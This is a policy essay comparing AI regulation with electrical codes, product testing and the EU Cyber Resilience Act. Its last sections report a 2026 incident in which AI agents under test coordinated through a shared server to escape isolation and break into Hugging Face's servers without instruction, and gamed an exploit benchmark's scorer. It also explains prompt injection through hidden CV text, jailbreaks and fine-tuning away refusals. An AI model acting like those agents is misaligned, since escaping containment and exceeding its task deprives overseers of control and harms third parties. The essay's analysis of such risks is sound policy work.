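In 1907 Wisconsin and New York gave state commissions power over electricity companies, and most states followed within about a decade. A commission typically protected a company from competition in its area. In return, the company had to serve everyone there who paid the prices the commission approved. The company generally may not refuse customers over what they plan to do with the power, which is nearly the opposite of how export controls on AI chips work.

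Commissions also regulate the electricity itself, commonly by requiring companies to keep the household supply within 5 percent of 120 volts. The National Electrical Safety Code covers the construction of power lines, including how high they must hang above a road. A federal agency first published the code in the 1910s, and most states have adopted it.

An electric company that sends too high a voltage into a house may have to pay for the damage. In *Ransome v. Wisconsin Electric Power* (1979), Wisconsin's highest court held that a utility could be strictly liable for a fire caused by such a surge. Once current at the right voltage has passed the meter, however, the customer is generally responsible for the wiring and appliances, unless the company knows of a dangerous fault and keeps supplying power.

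### Testing appliances

In 1893 insurers sent William Henry Merrill, an electrical engineer, to inspect the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair. The next year, with their support, he opened a small laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, or UL. Insurers paid for fire damage, so they wanted to know which products started fires.

A manufacturer that wants UL's mark on a toaster sends in samples. Engineers test them against a written standard, for example by measuring how hot the case gets and how much current leaks to the metal parts. If the toaster passes, UL lists it and lets the manufacturer use the mark. Inspectors then visit the factory, often unannounced, to check that the toasters leaving it match the ones that passed.

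Other laboratories now compete with UL. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, once required or implied that certain products had to be certified by UL or one other organisation, Factory Mutual. Rival laboratories complained that they were losing business as a result, according to OSHA, and the agency opened the system to any laboratory that met its criteria. These criteria, set out in the eCFR's *Definition and requirements for a nationally recognized testing laboratory*, require a laboratory to be completely independent of the manufacturers whose products it tests, to inspect production at their factories, and to check that companies use its mark properly. OSHA's recognition lasts five years.

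Equipment made for a single customer is an exception, since testing one machine the way a mass-produced toaster is tested would be expensive. PASS National's *OSHA Accepted* (2014) reproduces the rule, which lets the manufacturer decide from its own test data that the machine is safe for its intended use. The employer must keep the data for inspectors.

These are workplace rules. No general federal law requires a household toaster to carry a laboratory's mark, but many retailers will not stock one without it.

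The European Union relies more than the United States on manufacturers to check their own products. Its Low Voltage Directive covers most equipment that runs on 50 to 1,000 volts of alternating current. The manufacturer assesses the product, keeps technical documents, signs a declaration that the product meets the safety requirements and adds the CE mark. No independent laboratory has to approve the product, and the EU has since extended this approach to much software. National authorities can test products already on sale and order recalls. This is cheaper than the American system for an honest manufacturer, but an unsafe product can reach more homes before anyone independent examines it.

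### The wiring code

Insurers also wrote the first wiring rules. In 1881, New York's fire insurers required anyone who wanted to use electric lights to state how many lamps they planned to install and submit a three-foot sample of the wire, with an electrician's certificate of how much current it could carry. The National Board of Fire Underwriters, which represented insurers nationwide, adopted these rules in 1882, according to Mike Holt Enterprises' *NEC History and Purpose*. Edison opened his first large power station in New York the same year, so Williamson is wrong if he means that electricity went a long time without rules.

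By 1895 the United States had five conflicting electrical codes, which caused problems for manufacturers and electricians. Insurers, engineers, architects and electricity companies met in 1896 and sent a draft code to more than 1,200 people in the United States and Europe, according to PASS National. This led to the National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code* of 1897, which had 58 pages, according to *1897 NEC first 58 pages long*. The 2020 edition had nearly 900, according to NEMA's *The 1920 National Electrical Code* (2019).

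The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, has sponsored the Code since 1911. Electrical Contractor's *125 and Counting* notes that Merrill became the association's president that year and that four of UL's presidents have chaired the Code committee. The people who tested appliances therefore also had a lot of influence over the rules for wiring. IEEE's *National electric code* describes a three-year revision cycle for the Code.

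The Code has no legal force until a state or city adopts it, and some places amend it or use an old edition. Where it applies, an electrician usually needs a permit. An inspector checks the wiring before the builder closes the walls and again when the work is finished, and the electricity company may refuse to connect a new house until the wiring passes. Amateurs' work especially needed checking. In *Domestic Deaths from Electrocution*, Camps (1956) studied England and Wales, where electricity killed about 100 people a year. He found that accidents were rare when an expert had done the wiring, and blamed most deaths at home on the householder's ignorance and carelessness.

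Private rule-making also lets companies write rules against their competitors. In 1980 the association considered allowing plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires. Steel manufacturers recruited about 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at the annual meeting, and it lost by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the steel companies were not immune from antitrust law merely because governments routinely adopt the Code.

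### From the power station to a hair dryer

Different rules apply to each stage of the electricity supply to a new American house. Federally approved reliability standards require grid operators to keep the alternating current close to 60 cycles a second. The National Electrical Safety Code covers the power lines to the street, and the state utility commission's rules govern the voltage at the meter.

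Inside the house, the National Electrical Code applies. A 1,875-watt hair dryer at 120 volts draws 1,875 ÷ 120 = 15.6 amperes, enough to overload a 15-ampere circuit, but the Code requires a 20-ampere circuit for bathroom sockets. The socket must also have a ground-fault circuit interrupter (GFCI), which compares the current flowing out with the current coming back. If they differ by as little as 0.006 amperes, some current may be escaping through a person, and the device cuts the power before the shock can kill, according to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC).

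UL's standard for hand-held hair dryers requires a built-in device, usually in the plug, that cuts the power if the dryer falls into water. The standard is voluntary, but since 2011 the CPSC has treated dryers without this protection as a substantial hazard, so it can have them recalled.

The rules overlap because each has gaps. The Code usually applies only to new construction, so an old bathroom may have no GFCI. In that case, the device in a hair dryer's plug may be the only protection for someone who drops the dryer in the bath.

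### How much the rules achieved

*Ground Fault Circuit Interrupters*, by ESFI, a foundation that promotes electrical safety, claims that electrocutions involving consumer products fell by 93 percent between 1975 and 2020, from 562 deaths to 40. Over those years, the Code extended its GFCI requirement from outdoor sockets to bathrooms, garages, kitchens and elsewhere, and the number of homes with GFCIs grew from 13 million to almost 75 million.

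Much of that fall comes from a change in how the CPSC counted. Before 2002, its staff had less than half of the relevant death certificates and assumed that electrocutions in homes, on farms and in recreational areas involved consumer products. *2004 Electrocutions Associated with Consumer Products* (Hnatov, 2009) reports that once staff had nearly all the certificates, the estimate for 2002 dropped from 180 deaths to 60. ESFI's table combines the old and new estimates in one series. Under the old method alone, deaths fell from 562 in 1975 to 180 in 2001, a 68 percent drop. ESFI's latest figures also look too low. *Electrocutions Associated With Consumer Products* (Hanway, Massie and Seebruck, 2023) estimates 90 deaths in 2020, more than twice ESFI's number.

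The total for all electrocutions is more reliable, because nobody has to decide whether a product was involved. It fell 77 percent, from 1,224 in 1975 to 281 in 2020. The population grew by about half, so the risk per person fell by roughly 85 percent.

GFCIs were not the only cause of this decline in electrocutions. They do not protect someone whose ladder touches a power line, and *2001 Electrocutions Associated with Consumer Products* (Chowdhury 2004) attributes 9 percent of that year's consumer electrocutions to such accidents. Manufacturers also replaced metal tool cases with plastic ones during these decades. ESFI nevertheless estimates that there would be 603 percent more electrocutions without GFCIs. It counts an average of 249 a year from 2011 to 2023, so its estimate implies about 1,750 a year without GFCIs, far more than in any year in its table.

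The best evidence for any single rule concerns hair dryers. In 1984 the CPSC estimated that dryers falling into bath water killed about 30 people a year, 20 of them children, according to CPSC's *Electrical Safety Awareness Month*. UL's standard began to require immersion protection in 1987, and UL strengthened the requirement in 1991. *The impact of immersion protection requirements on hair dryer electrocutions* (2012) compared death rates before and after, adjusting for the numbers of dryers in use and homes with GFCIs. It estimated that the requirements cut the rate by 96.6 percent and prevented about 280 deaths by 2007. A voluntary private standard can work very well when the fault is specific and a cheap device fixes it.

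Extending protection further may be less worthwhile. Karels (2003), in *Economic Considerations*, estimated for the CPSC that GFCIs on ten more circuits would cost about $50 in a new home and bring benefits of $86 to $100, if the devices lasted 40 years. The estimate used an average of 196 consumer deaths a year, based on the old counting method. If the true number was a third of that, as the recount for 2002 suggests, the benefits would be about $30, less than the cost. The newer count leaves out some deaths from household wiring that GFCIs might prevent, so the benefits could be higher.

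The Code's panels do not always base their decisions on such calculations. *GFCI language expansion*, by the electrical equipment maker Eaton, says that accidents involving three children helped persuade panel members to widen the requirements in 2020.

Consumer electrocutions have risen recently, and a major reason is a craft called fractal wood burning. Hobbyists take the transformer out of a microwave oven and use its high voltage to burn patterns into wood. Hanway and colleagues found that a third of the consumer electrocutions reported from 2018 to 2020 explicitly involved it. The oven was safe when it left the factory, and a GFCI in the wall usually cannot detect a shock from the transformer's output.

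### Electricity, steam and the claim about uses

Williamson is partly right that governments regulated applications of electricity. UL's standard for hair dryers does not apply to drills. But the limits on voltage, the rules for power lines and most of the wiring code apply whether the current runs a dryer, a drill or Ng's blender. These are upstream rules on a general-purpose technology, and the electricity industry grew enormously under them.

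Electrical safety rules are meant only to prevent fires and shocks, which electricity can cause whatever people use it for. They are therefore a better precedent for rules on faults that appear across an AI model's many uses than for holding developers responsible for what criminals do with their models.

The history of steam also supports Williamson less than he suggests. In April 1838 the boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed about 150 people. Congress passed an inspection law that year, but it required inspectors to check that boilers were safe without defining "safe", and many inspectors knew little about steamboats. After another disaster in 1852, Congress specified boiler materials and required water-pressure tests for boilers and licences for pilots and engineers. Enforcement remained poor. In 1865 the *Sultana*, overloaded and with a badly repaired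 boiler, exploded on the Mississippi and killed an estimated 1,700 people. In 1871 Congress created a national inspection service that could also limit the number of passengers.

These laws covered steamboats, so they fit his description of rules for applications. But they regulated how companies built the boiler as well as how crews ran the boat, and later rules extended beyond a single application. After a boiler explosion killed 58 people at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, in 1905, the state adopted construction rules for most boilers on land, whatever the steam powered. In 1914 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers approved a model code that many states made law.

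Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 is better evidence for Williamson's worry about premature rules. It required a person carrying a red flag to walk at least 60 yards ahead of any self-propelled road vehicle, and limited speeds to 4 miles an hour, or 2 in towns. Parliament wrote the law for heavy steam engines, but it also applied to the light motor cars of the 1890s until 1896, when Parliament removed the flag requirement and raised the limit to 14 miles an hour. The Act regulated how people used vehicles, so rules on use can go out of date as badly as rules on technology.

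### Whether AI could have its own UL

Insurers made the private system work because they paid for fire damage and could refuse to cover a badly wired building. They had done much the same for steam. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured.

Insurance-backed safety testing is only beginning for AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, combines a standard for AI agents with independent tests and insurance. Other insurers are becoming more reluctant to cover AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. Insurance also suits frequent, smaller AI harms better than rare catastrophes. Insurers can learn from fire claims and set prices because fires are frequent and most are small compared with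 an insurer's funds. The catastrophes addressed by SB 1047 would be rare and might bankrupt an insurer, so it would have little financial reason to prevent losses beyond what it could pay.

Electrical faults are also easy to measure. Two laboratories testing whether a circuit is leaking 0.006 amperes will get much the same answer. Some faults in AI systems, such as sending one customer's records to another, are almost as clear, but tests for dangerous abilities are much less settled.

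A public agency can prompt private bodies that are slow to act. In 1992 the CPSC asked industry for a device to prevent fires from electrical arcs, which occur when current jumps across damaged wiring. According to ANSI's *Arc Fault Circuit Interrupter Standard*, manufacturers began developing one and planned to work with safety organisations to get it into the Code. This drew on the manufacturers' expertise, but also let them help write a requirement to buy their own product. AI developers would have the same conflict of interest if an agency asked them to design safety tests.

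Electricity and AI probably differ most in how fast they change. The current in an American socket has barely changed in a century, so a committee can spend three years on a revision without falling far behind. The Code first required GFCIs for outdoor sockets in 1971 and extended the requirement to kitchens only in 1987. AI developers release several generations of models in three years, and a detailed test for one generation may be useless for the next. A slower process could still work for things that change less, such as how developers protect a model's weights from theft or report accidents.

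## The EU Cyber Resilience Act's duties on software makers

In April 2024, Jeremy Howard compared AI models to tools including the web browser. Six months later, the European Union adopted the *Cyber Resilience Act* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), which puts duties on the makers of browsers and most other software. The Act takes the EU's existing approach to electrical appliances, whose makers declare them safe and add the CE mark, and extends it to software.

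Perault's claim that no single law governs how companies build computers was about the United States. The EU's act, which came into force in December 2024, covers computers and the programs that run on them. It is a close precedent for rules on AI models because much of what it regulates is software that people can copy easily and use for unrelated purposes. Most of its duties apply only from 11 December 2027, so nobody can yet measure how well they work. The main exception, a duty to report certain attacks, took effect on 11 September 2026.

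### What software makers must do

The act covers hardware and software that companies supply commercially in the EU, even free of charge, if users can be expected to connect the product to a device or network. It exempts products made only for defence, as well as medical devices, cars and certified aviation products, which have their own rules.

A spreadsheet program therefore falls under the act, although its maker doesn't know whether a customer will use it to plan a wedding or run a factory. The maker must assess the security risks of the program's intended purpose and its "reasonably foreseeable use", which includes likely uses the maker did not intend. This is easier than predicting every use, because the maker can foresee that people will open files from strangers, whatever the files contain, and can design the program so that a malicious file does not take over the computer.

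The maker uses this assessment to decide how the act's "essential cybersecurity requirements" apply. Where they are relevant, the product must:

- have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when the maker puts it on sale
- have secure default settings
- keep out unauthorised users and protect the data it holds
- collect only the data it needs
- allow the maker to fix vulnerabilities through updates.

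The maker must also keep a list of the product's software components, test its security regularly, give people a way to report flaws, and fix flaws without delay. Security updates must normally be free. The maker must provide this support for as long as people are likely to use the product, and for at least five years unless its expected use is shorter. After releasing a new version, a maker can usually stop updating the old one if customers can upgrade without paying for the new version or for new equipment.

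### Self-assessment and outside checks

Most makers can assess their own products, but the act requires stricter checks for products whose failure could expose many others.

| Type of product | Examples | How the maker shows that it complies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Word processors, games | Its own assessment |
| Important, class I | Browsers, operating systems, password managers, smart-home assistants | Its own assessment if it fully applies recognised standards or certification schemes; otherwise an outside body's |
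| Important, class II | Firewalls, software that runs several operating systems on one machine | An outside body's assessment or a European security certificate |
| Critical | Smartcards, smart-meter gateways | A European certificate if the Commission requires one; otherwise the same as class II |

The act classifies a product by its core function, so an accounting program with a built-in firewall remains an ordinary product. Operating systems are about as general-purpose as software can be, yet the act treats them more strictly than games because a flaw in an operating system endangers everything that runs on it.

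Under the class I rule, the maker of a secure browser still has to pay an outside body to assess it if no suitable technical standard exists. In February 2025 the Commission asked the European standards organisations for 41 standards, with deadlines from August 2026 to October 2027. The last deadline falls six weeks before the act applies in full, which leaves makers little time to adapt if the work is late. The Commission can write its own specifications if the standards organisations fail to deliver.

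A shortage of outside certification bodies could also cause delays. The act requires member states to try to have enough of them by 11 December 2026, a year before makers will need their certificates.

Linklaters' *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reports that companies preparing for the act have also found its wording unclear, especially on open-source projects, remote data processing and older products. The Commission published draft guidance in March 2026 and a final version of more than 80 pages on 27 July, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). The guidance has 67 examples, use cases and flowcharts but is not binding, according to TechInformed's *Manufacturers face 24 hour EU cyber reporting deadline from September* (2026).

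National authorities will enforce the act and can order a maker to fix, withdraw or recall a product. They can fine a company that fails to meet the essential requirements up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Free code and the companies that use it

In December 2021 security researchers disclosed a flaw in Log4j, a free library of code that programmers build into their software to record what it does. The flaw let attackers take control of computers, and many companies did not know which of their products contained Log4j. The volunteers who maintained it earned nothing from those products.

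The Commission's first proposal for the act, in September 2022, exempted open-source software only if it was developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. It suggested that charging for technical support could count as commercial. In April 2023 the Eclipse Foundation, the Open Source Initiative, Linux Foundation Europe and other groups warned that the proposal would discourage open-source development. The Python Software Foundation, which supports a popular programming language, feared that it might be liable for any product containing Python code, although it earned nothing from those products.

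Parliament and the member states changed the text considerably. Whether the final act applies depends mainly on whether the supplier makes money from the software itself, and little on how the project pays for its development. A foundation can accept donations or charge for support at cost, and a non-profit organisation is exempt if it spends all its surplus on its non-profit aims. Programmers who contribute code to someone else's project have no duties under the act, and merely hosting code on a public website does not count as supplying it.

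The legislators also created a category, "open-source software stewards", for organisations, such as some foundations, that give sustained support to open-source software that businesses will use. A steward must write a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report some attacks. It does not have to certify the software, and the authorities cannot fine it.

The company that builds free code into a commercial product has most of the duties. It must take care that the code does not make its product insecure, for example by checking whether the maintainers issue regular updates, searching databases of known flaws or running its own tests. It is responsible for fixing vulnerabilities in the whole product, including in code it did not write. If it finds a flaw in a free library, it must tell the maintainers and share any fix it develops.

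This division is sensible because companies can pay for testing out of product sales, revenue that volunteers don't have. It also resembles the American rule for component makers, under which a blender company is responsible for a dangerous blender even if the motor is at fault. The main weakness is that companies may overwhelm volunteers with questions and bug reports, and the act does not require companies to pay them.

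Someone who substantially changes a product and supplies it commercially takes on a manufacturer's duties for the part affected, or for the whole product if the change affects its overall security. A change is substantial if it affects the product's compliance or intended purpose, whereas SB 1047's test for fine-tuned models was the amount of computing power used.

### Reporting a flaw in a shared library

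Suppose a company sells doorbell cameras in France, Germany and Spain. The cameras use a free software library to process video. At 9 a.m. on Monday 5 October 2026, the company confirms that an intruder has exploited a flaw in the library to watch customers' homes.

The company must send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday, naming the countries where it knows the camera is on sale. By 9 a.m. on Thursday it must describe the flaw and the attack in general terms and explain what it and its customers can do. If it releases a fix on 19 October, it has until 2 November to submit a final report on how serious the flaw was, what harm it caused and how the fix works. It must also tell the affected customers, and sometimes all its customers.

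The company files these reports on a website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must choose the national response team of the country where it mainly takes decisions about its products' security. If its head office is in Paris but its security engineers are in Munich, it should probably choose the German team. Mondaq's *It's LIVE* (2026) suggests that for most companies the right place will be an engineering site, but notes that neither the Commission nor ENISA had published a list of factors for deciding. A company that chooses the wrong team may have to file again, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026).

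ENISA normally sees the report at the same time as the German team, which must pass it to the French and Spanish teams without delay. The German team can wait in exceptional circumstances, for example if the company is about to release a fix and spreading the news would help attackers.

The volunteers who wrote the library do not have to report anything. From December 2027, a foundation that acts as the library's steward will have to report an exploited flaw if it is involved in developing the library. A company that sold the library would already have to report the flaw once it learned of the attack.

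The act is less clear about a thermostat maker that uses the same library but knows of no attack on its own customers. Under the act's definition, a flaw is "actively exploited" if there is reliable evidence that an attacker has used it in a system without the owner's permission. This could include an attack on another company's doorbell, so the thermostat maker might have to report the flaw too. But the act's preamble describes a breach that results from a flaw in the manufacturer's own product, which suggests that the thermostat maker would not have to report it.

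The reporting duty was controversial because it requires companies to tell governments about flaws the companies have not yet fixed. In October 2023, dozens of security specialists warned in an open letter that intelligence agencies could exploit these reports and that hackers might steal them. Legislators kept the 24-hour deadline but let national teams delay sharing a report, and in some cases ENISA at first receives only general information. Fewer people therefore know about an unfixed flaw, but the company's national team still receives the details.

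The reporting website opened on 11 September with limited functions. Help Net Security reports that it was available only in English and that companies had to enter each report by hand because their systems could not submit reports automatically. The website was to start accepting voluntary reports, including those about near misses, later. By 11 September 2028, ENISA must produce its first report on trends in the notifications, and the Commission must assess how well the website works.

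The duty covers products already on the market, as Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* (2026) points out. Law firms have warned that companies that report late already risk the act's largest fines, but this is doubtful because the article on fines does not apply until December 2027. Even then, authorities will not be able to fine small companies for missing the 24-hour deadline.

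### Security and misuse

Suppose an employer uses an AI program to rank job applications. An applicant hides a sentence in his CV, in white text on a white background, telling the program to rank him first. If the program follows the instruction, an outsider has changed its behaviour without the employer's permission. This is a security problem, and if the act covers the program, its maker has to guard against it.

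Now suppose the employer tells the same program to reject every applicant over 50. Nobody has attacked the program, and it is doing what the employer wants. The employer has probably broken age discrimination laws, but the maker has not broken the Cyber Resilience Act by failing to prevent this.

The act's requirements consistently protect the user from other people. A product must guard its data, programs and settings against changes "not authorised by the user". This requirement doesn't cover a user who fine-tunes an open-weight model on his own computer until it stops refusing harmful requests, because he authorised the change himself. The act mentions "reasonably foreseeable misuse" only to require instructions that warn customers if such misuse could create significant cybersecurity risks. A camera maker might have to warn customers against connecting its camera to the internet without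 a password, but it need not stop them from using the camera to spy on their neighbours.

People in the AI debate often use "safety" or "security" for both attacks on customers and misuse by customers, which makes the act look like a better precedent for SB 1047 than it is. The act supports requiring AI developers to protect customers from attackers, fix flaws and report incidents, but gives little support to requiring them to stop customers from making weapons. Ng's claim that nobody can make a model that is impossible to misuse is an argument against that last requirement and has little bearing on the others.

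The distinction is harder to apply when a customer attacks a model on the developer's own servers. A customer who uses a jailbreak to get instructions for a cyberattack is misusing a service he is allowed to use, but he is also defeating its safeguards without the developer's permission. A jailbreak that exposes another customer's conversations would clearly be a security breach, but one that only produces a harmful answer fits the act less well because the system's data and functions may remain intact.

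The act also does not directly require developers to protect model weights from theft, which was one of SB 1047's main aims. Its rules cover the security of products and the remote services they depend on. According to its preamble, the rules for those services do not extend to the manufacturer's networks as a whole. A developer would have to report a break-in that let an attacker insert malicious code into an update, but perhaps not one in which the attacker only copied the weights.

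### Downloadable, hosted and high-risk AI

The act's definitions do not mention AI models. They define software as "computer code", and it is unclear whether a file of numerical weights qualifies. A commercial program that contains a model and runs it on the customer's laptop is clearly software, so its maker would be responsible for the security of the whole product, including the model.

If a file of weights counts as software, the open-source exemption would cover only some published models. The act defines open-source software as software whose source code is public and whose licence lets everyone use, change and share it freely. Meta's Llama licences restrict some uses, so Llama probably does not meet this definition. Meta gives the models away, but the act can treat free distribution as commercial if the supplier intends to make money from it in another way.

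Whether the act covers a hosted model depends on how customers reach it. The act covers remote processing if a product needs it to perform one of its functions and the product's manufacturer is responsible for the processing software. If a developer sells a phone app that sends every question to the developer's own model, the act covers both the app and the processing on the developer's servers. If another company's app uses the same model, the model is probably not part of that company's product, because the developer designed and runs it.

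Someone who uses the model only through a website is probably using a cloud service, which a different EU law covers. Mondaq's *24-hour Reporting Deadline Under The EU Cyber Resilience Act Now In Effect* (2026) also describes standalone cloud services as generally excluded from the act. But the boundary may be less clear. DLA Piper's *Cyber Resilience Act* notes, in its discussion of the Commission's draft guidance, that a company can make software available in the EU through remote access as well as by download. The act could therefore cover a model in an app but not the same model on a website, although an attack on it might do equal harm in both cases.

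The Cyber Resilience Act has specific rules for only one kind of AI, high-risk systems, a category the EU's separate AI Act uses for systems in sensitive areas such as hiring. A high-risk system that is also a product under the Cyber Resilience Act must meet that act's security requirements. If its maker shows that it does, the law treats it as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements too, but not those on accuracy and robustness. The maker usually follows the AI Act's assessment procedure, so it does not need two assessments. But the Cyber Resilience Act's stricter checks for important and critical products still apply if the AI Act would let the maker assess the system itself.

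The maker of a high-risk system must consider attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data used to train a model, and prompt injection, which uses hidden instructions like those in the applicant's CV. Developers have made such attacks harder but have not eliminated them. This could be a serious problem under a law that forbids selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, because engineers can often fix an ordinary flaw by changing a few lines of code but cannot make a model immune to prompt injection that way.

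If a requirement is incompatible with the nature of a product, the act lets the maker explain this in its documentation and deal with the risk by other means, such as limiting the product's intended use or warning users. The maker of the hiring program could strip hidden text from CVs, or sell the program only to employers who agree to have a person read every application. It is uncertain whether the authorities would accept this approach for a flaw that affects nearly every product built on a language model.

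## Where general-purpose AI fits and breaks the precedents

The maker of a hiring program may be unable to remove the underlying model's vulnerability to prompt injection. That is unusual for software, but makers of other goods often face hazards they cannot remove. The law controls who may hold a strong radioactive source because no manufacturer can make one safe to carry in a pocket. Hair dryers can be built to cut their own power in the bath, so regulators treat those without this protection as hazardous. Whether the maker can remove the hazard is one of seven facts about a technology that explain much of how governments regulate it.

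| Technology | Can the maker find the hazard before sale? | Can it remove the hazard and keep the product useful? | Can anyone trace the holders? | Is copying cheap? | Is it easy to alter? | Can it act without a user's instruction? | Do its users have a regulator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial chemicals | Mostly | Seldom | Business buyers | No | For chemists | No | Workplace inspectors |
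| Medicines | Mostly | Seldom | Through prescriptions | No | Seldom | No | Medical boards |
| Pesticides | Mostly | Partly | Restricted products only | No | Seldom | No | State inspectors |
| Pathogens | Yes | Sometimes | Through licences | For a laboratory | For a laboratory | Yes, by spreading | Yes |
| Radioactive sources | Yes | No | Through licences | No | Seldom | No | Yes |
| Encryption software | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Seldom |
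| AI chips | No, it depends on the buyer | No | Partly | No | No | No | Seldom |
| Firearms | Yes | No | To the first buyer | No | Some models | No | Partly |
| Electrical appliances | Yes | Usually | Seldom | No | Seldom | No | Building inspectors, for wiring |
| Ordinary software | Partly | Usually | Sometimes | Yes | If the source code is public | Seldom | In some industries |
| AI on the developer's servers | Partly | Partly | Through accounts | Only for someone with the weights | Within the developer's limits | Yes | In some industries |
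| Open-weight AI | Partly | Until someone alters it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | In some industries |

No older technology matches AI on every point. An open-weight model is closest to encryption software, while a model on the developer's own servers is easier to control than most chemicals. But AI agents can take actions nobody asked for, and among the older technologies only pathogens do anything similar.

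Alteration matters because it can remove a developer's safeguards. Fine-tuning can remove an open-weight model's refusals, usually for a tiny fraction of the original training cost, and no safeguard has yet proved reliable against it. Requiring developers to install safeguards therefore achieves much more for hosted models than for open-weight ones.

Rules on use work best where a regulator already knows the field. A labour agency can investigate a biased hiring program, and the FDA can examine software that reads medical scans, but no agency supervises someone who runs an AI agent at home.

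### Whether safety is a property of the model

Narayanan and Kapoor, whom Ng credited with his premise about applications, argue in AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property* that a developer often cannot find or remove the hazard. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2024) publicised the piece in March 2024.

Suppose someone asks a model for an email telling an employee that a deadline is near and he must click a link. This could be an ordinary reminder or a phishing email, which tricks the reader into visiting a harmful website. The harm comes from the website, which the model has no information about, so the developer could prevent phishing only by making the model refuse to write emails. Narayanan and Kapoor find the same problem with disinformation, since a propagandist can ask for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context himself. It also arises with biological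 weapons, because most of a terrorist's questions would be about ordinary biology. They conclude that the main defences should be outside the model, for example in email filters.

This is a better argument than the comparison with electric motors, because it identifies what the model lacks. But it has limits, most of which Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. They are writing mainly about misuse and think the argument applies less strongly to accidents. They make an exception for material that is harmful however it is used, such as images of child sexual abuse. They also accept that a developer may reasonably make a model refuse all nude images, although many would be harmless.

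So a lot depends on how much honest users would lose if a model refused a task, and this differs from one ability to another. Refusing to write emails would ruin an office assistant, while refusing to write a working attack on a web browser would inconvenience a fairly small number of security researchers, whom the developer can vet.

*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a direct reply to the essay, argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of use, and objects to ruling out either in general. Evaluations from 2026 support this view because they measured dangerous abilities without information about who would use the model. OpenAI tests its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that require a model to exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), by July its models had produced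 a correct answer at least once for 700 of them. The American and British institutes that assessed Kimi K3 that month also found large differences between models attempting the same attacks.

In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor judged that open models added little to the risk of people automatically finding software flaws. That judgement now needs revisiting, but their method of comparing each model with what attackers already had still seems right. They also favour testing for new abilities so that defenders have early warning. They would have outsiders do this testing, because a developer that finds a dangerous ability it cannot remove must either withhold the model or admit the danger when releasing it, and so may prefer not to test.

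Tests are better evidence of danger than of safety. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that no regulator could anticipate every task, tool and setting, including tools developed after the test, and recommends continuous evaluation instead. A passed test therefore does not guarantee safety, but a failed one is still evidence of danger, since a model that has broken into a browser in a test can presumably do so elsewhere.

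Scores can also be misleading. In July, many agents worked out their ExploitGym answers without carrying out the required attack, and OpenAI's scorer did not check how they had found them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers, although nobody had told them to. Comparisons with tools do not cover this case, because a tool such as a hammer does nothing until someone uses it. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so there was no customer to regulate or criminal to punish.

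OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack so that it could design safeguards before releasing any of them. It had switched off the filters that normally block such work, and it meant to keep the agents isolated from each other and from the internet. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on them found ways to exchange messages through a shared internal server, and then to reach the internet through it.

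METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, sent three researchers to OpenAI for a total of six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents divided up the work and reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Some noted in their recorded reasoning that the attack was outside their task but took part anyway.

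The attack did not help the agents cheat their way to higher scores. They had wrongly inferred that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and the three researchers think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more weight on the agents looking for solutions online, but agrees that the attack did not improve their scores. Its technical report adds that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

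The outside investigation was thorough for its length, but the researchers had to rely heavily on AI tools to read the records, and they did not check OpenAI's own report. OpenAI could also remove confidential details, though they say any important removals are marked.

The agents did not act entirely on their own initiative. OpenAI had told them to hack test software, and the research model rarely gave up on a task. But no person chose Hugging Face as a target, and OpenAI describes the agents' conduct as "dangerous actions that no human directed".

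### Duties on whoever runs the agents

A critic of model-level rules can answer that this was a failure of containment. If a laboratory lets anthrax escape, the authorities can act against the laboratory. Similarly, the law could require anyone who runs powerful AI agents to isolate them, monitor them and stop them when something goes wrong.

OpenAI's record in the preceding weeks supports this answer. By late May, one of its teams had seen an agent use the improvised message system and reach the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on duty advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents' activity crashed the internal server on 4 July. OpenAI then closed some of the routes the agents had used, but the people leading the response did not understand why the messages mattered, and testing resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before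 Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI says that the safeguards in its products would have detected the attack as unsafe. A duty to investigate the first escape fully before running more tests might well have prevented the second.

Existing laws on conduct are less useful here. The main American hacking law punishes people who intentionally break into computers, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI intended this. Hugging Face could try to sue for negligence, but only after the harm was done.

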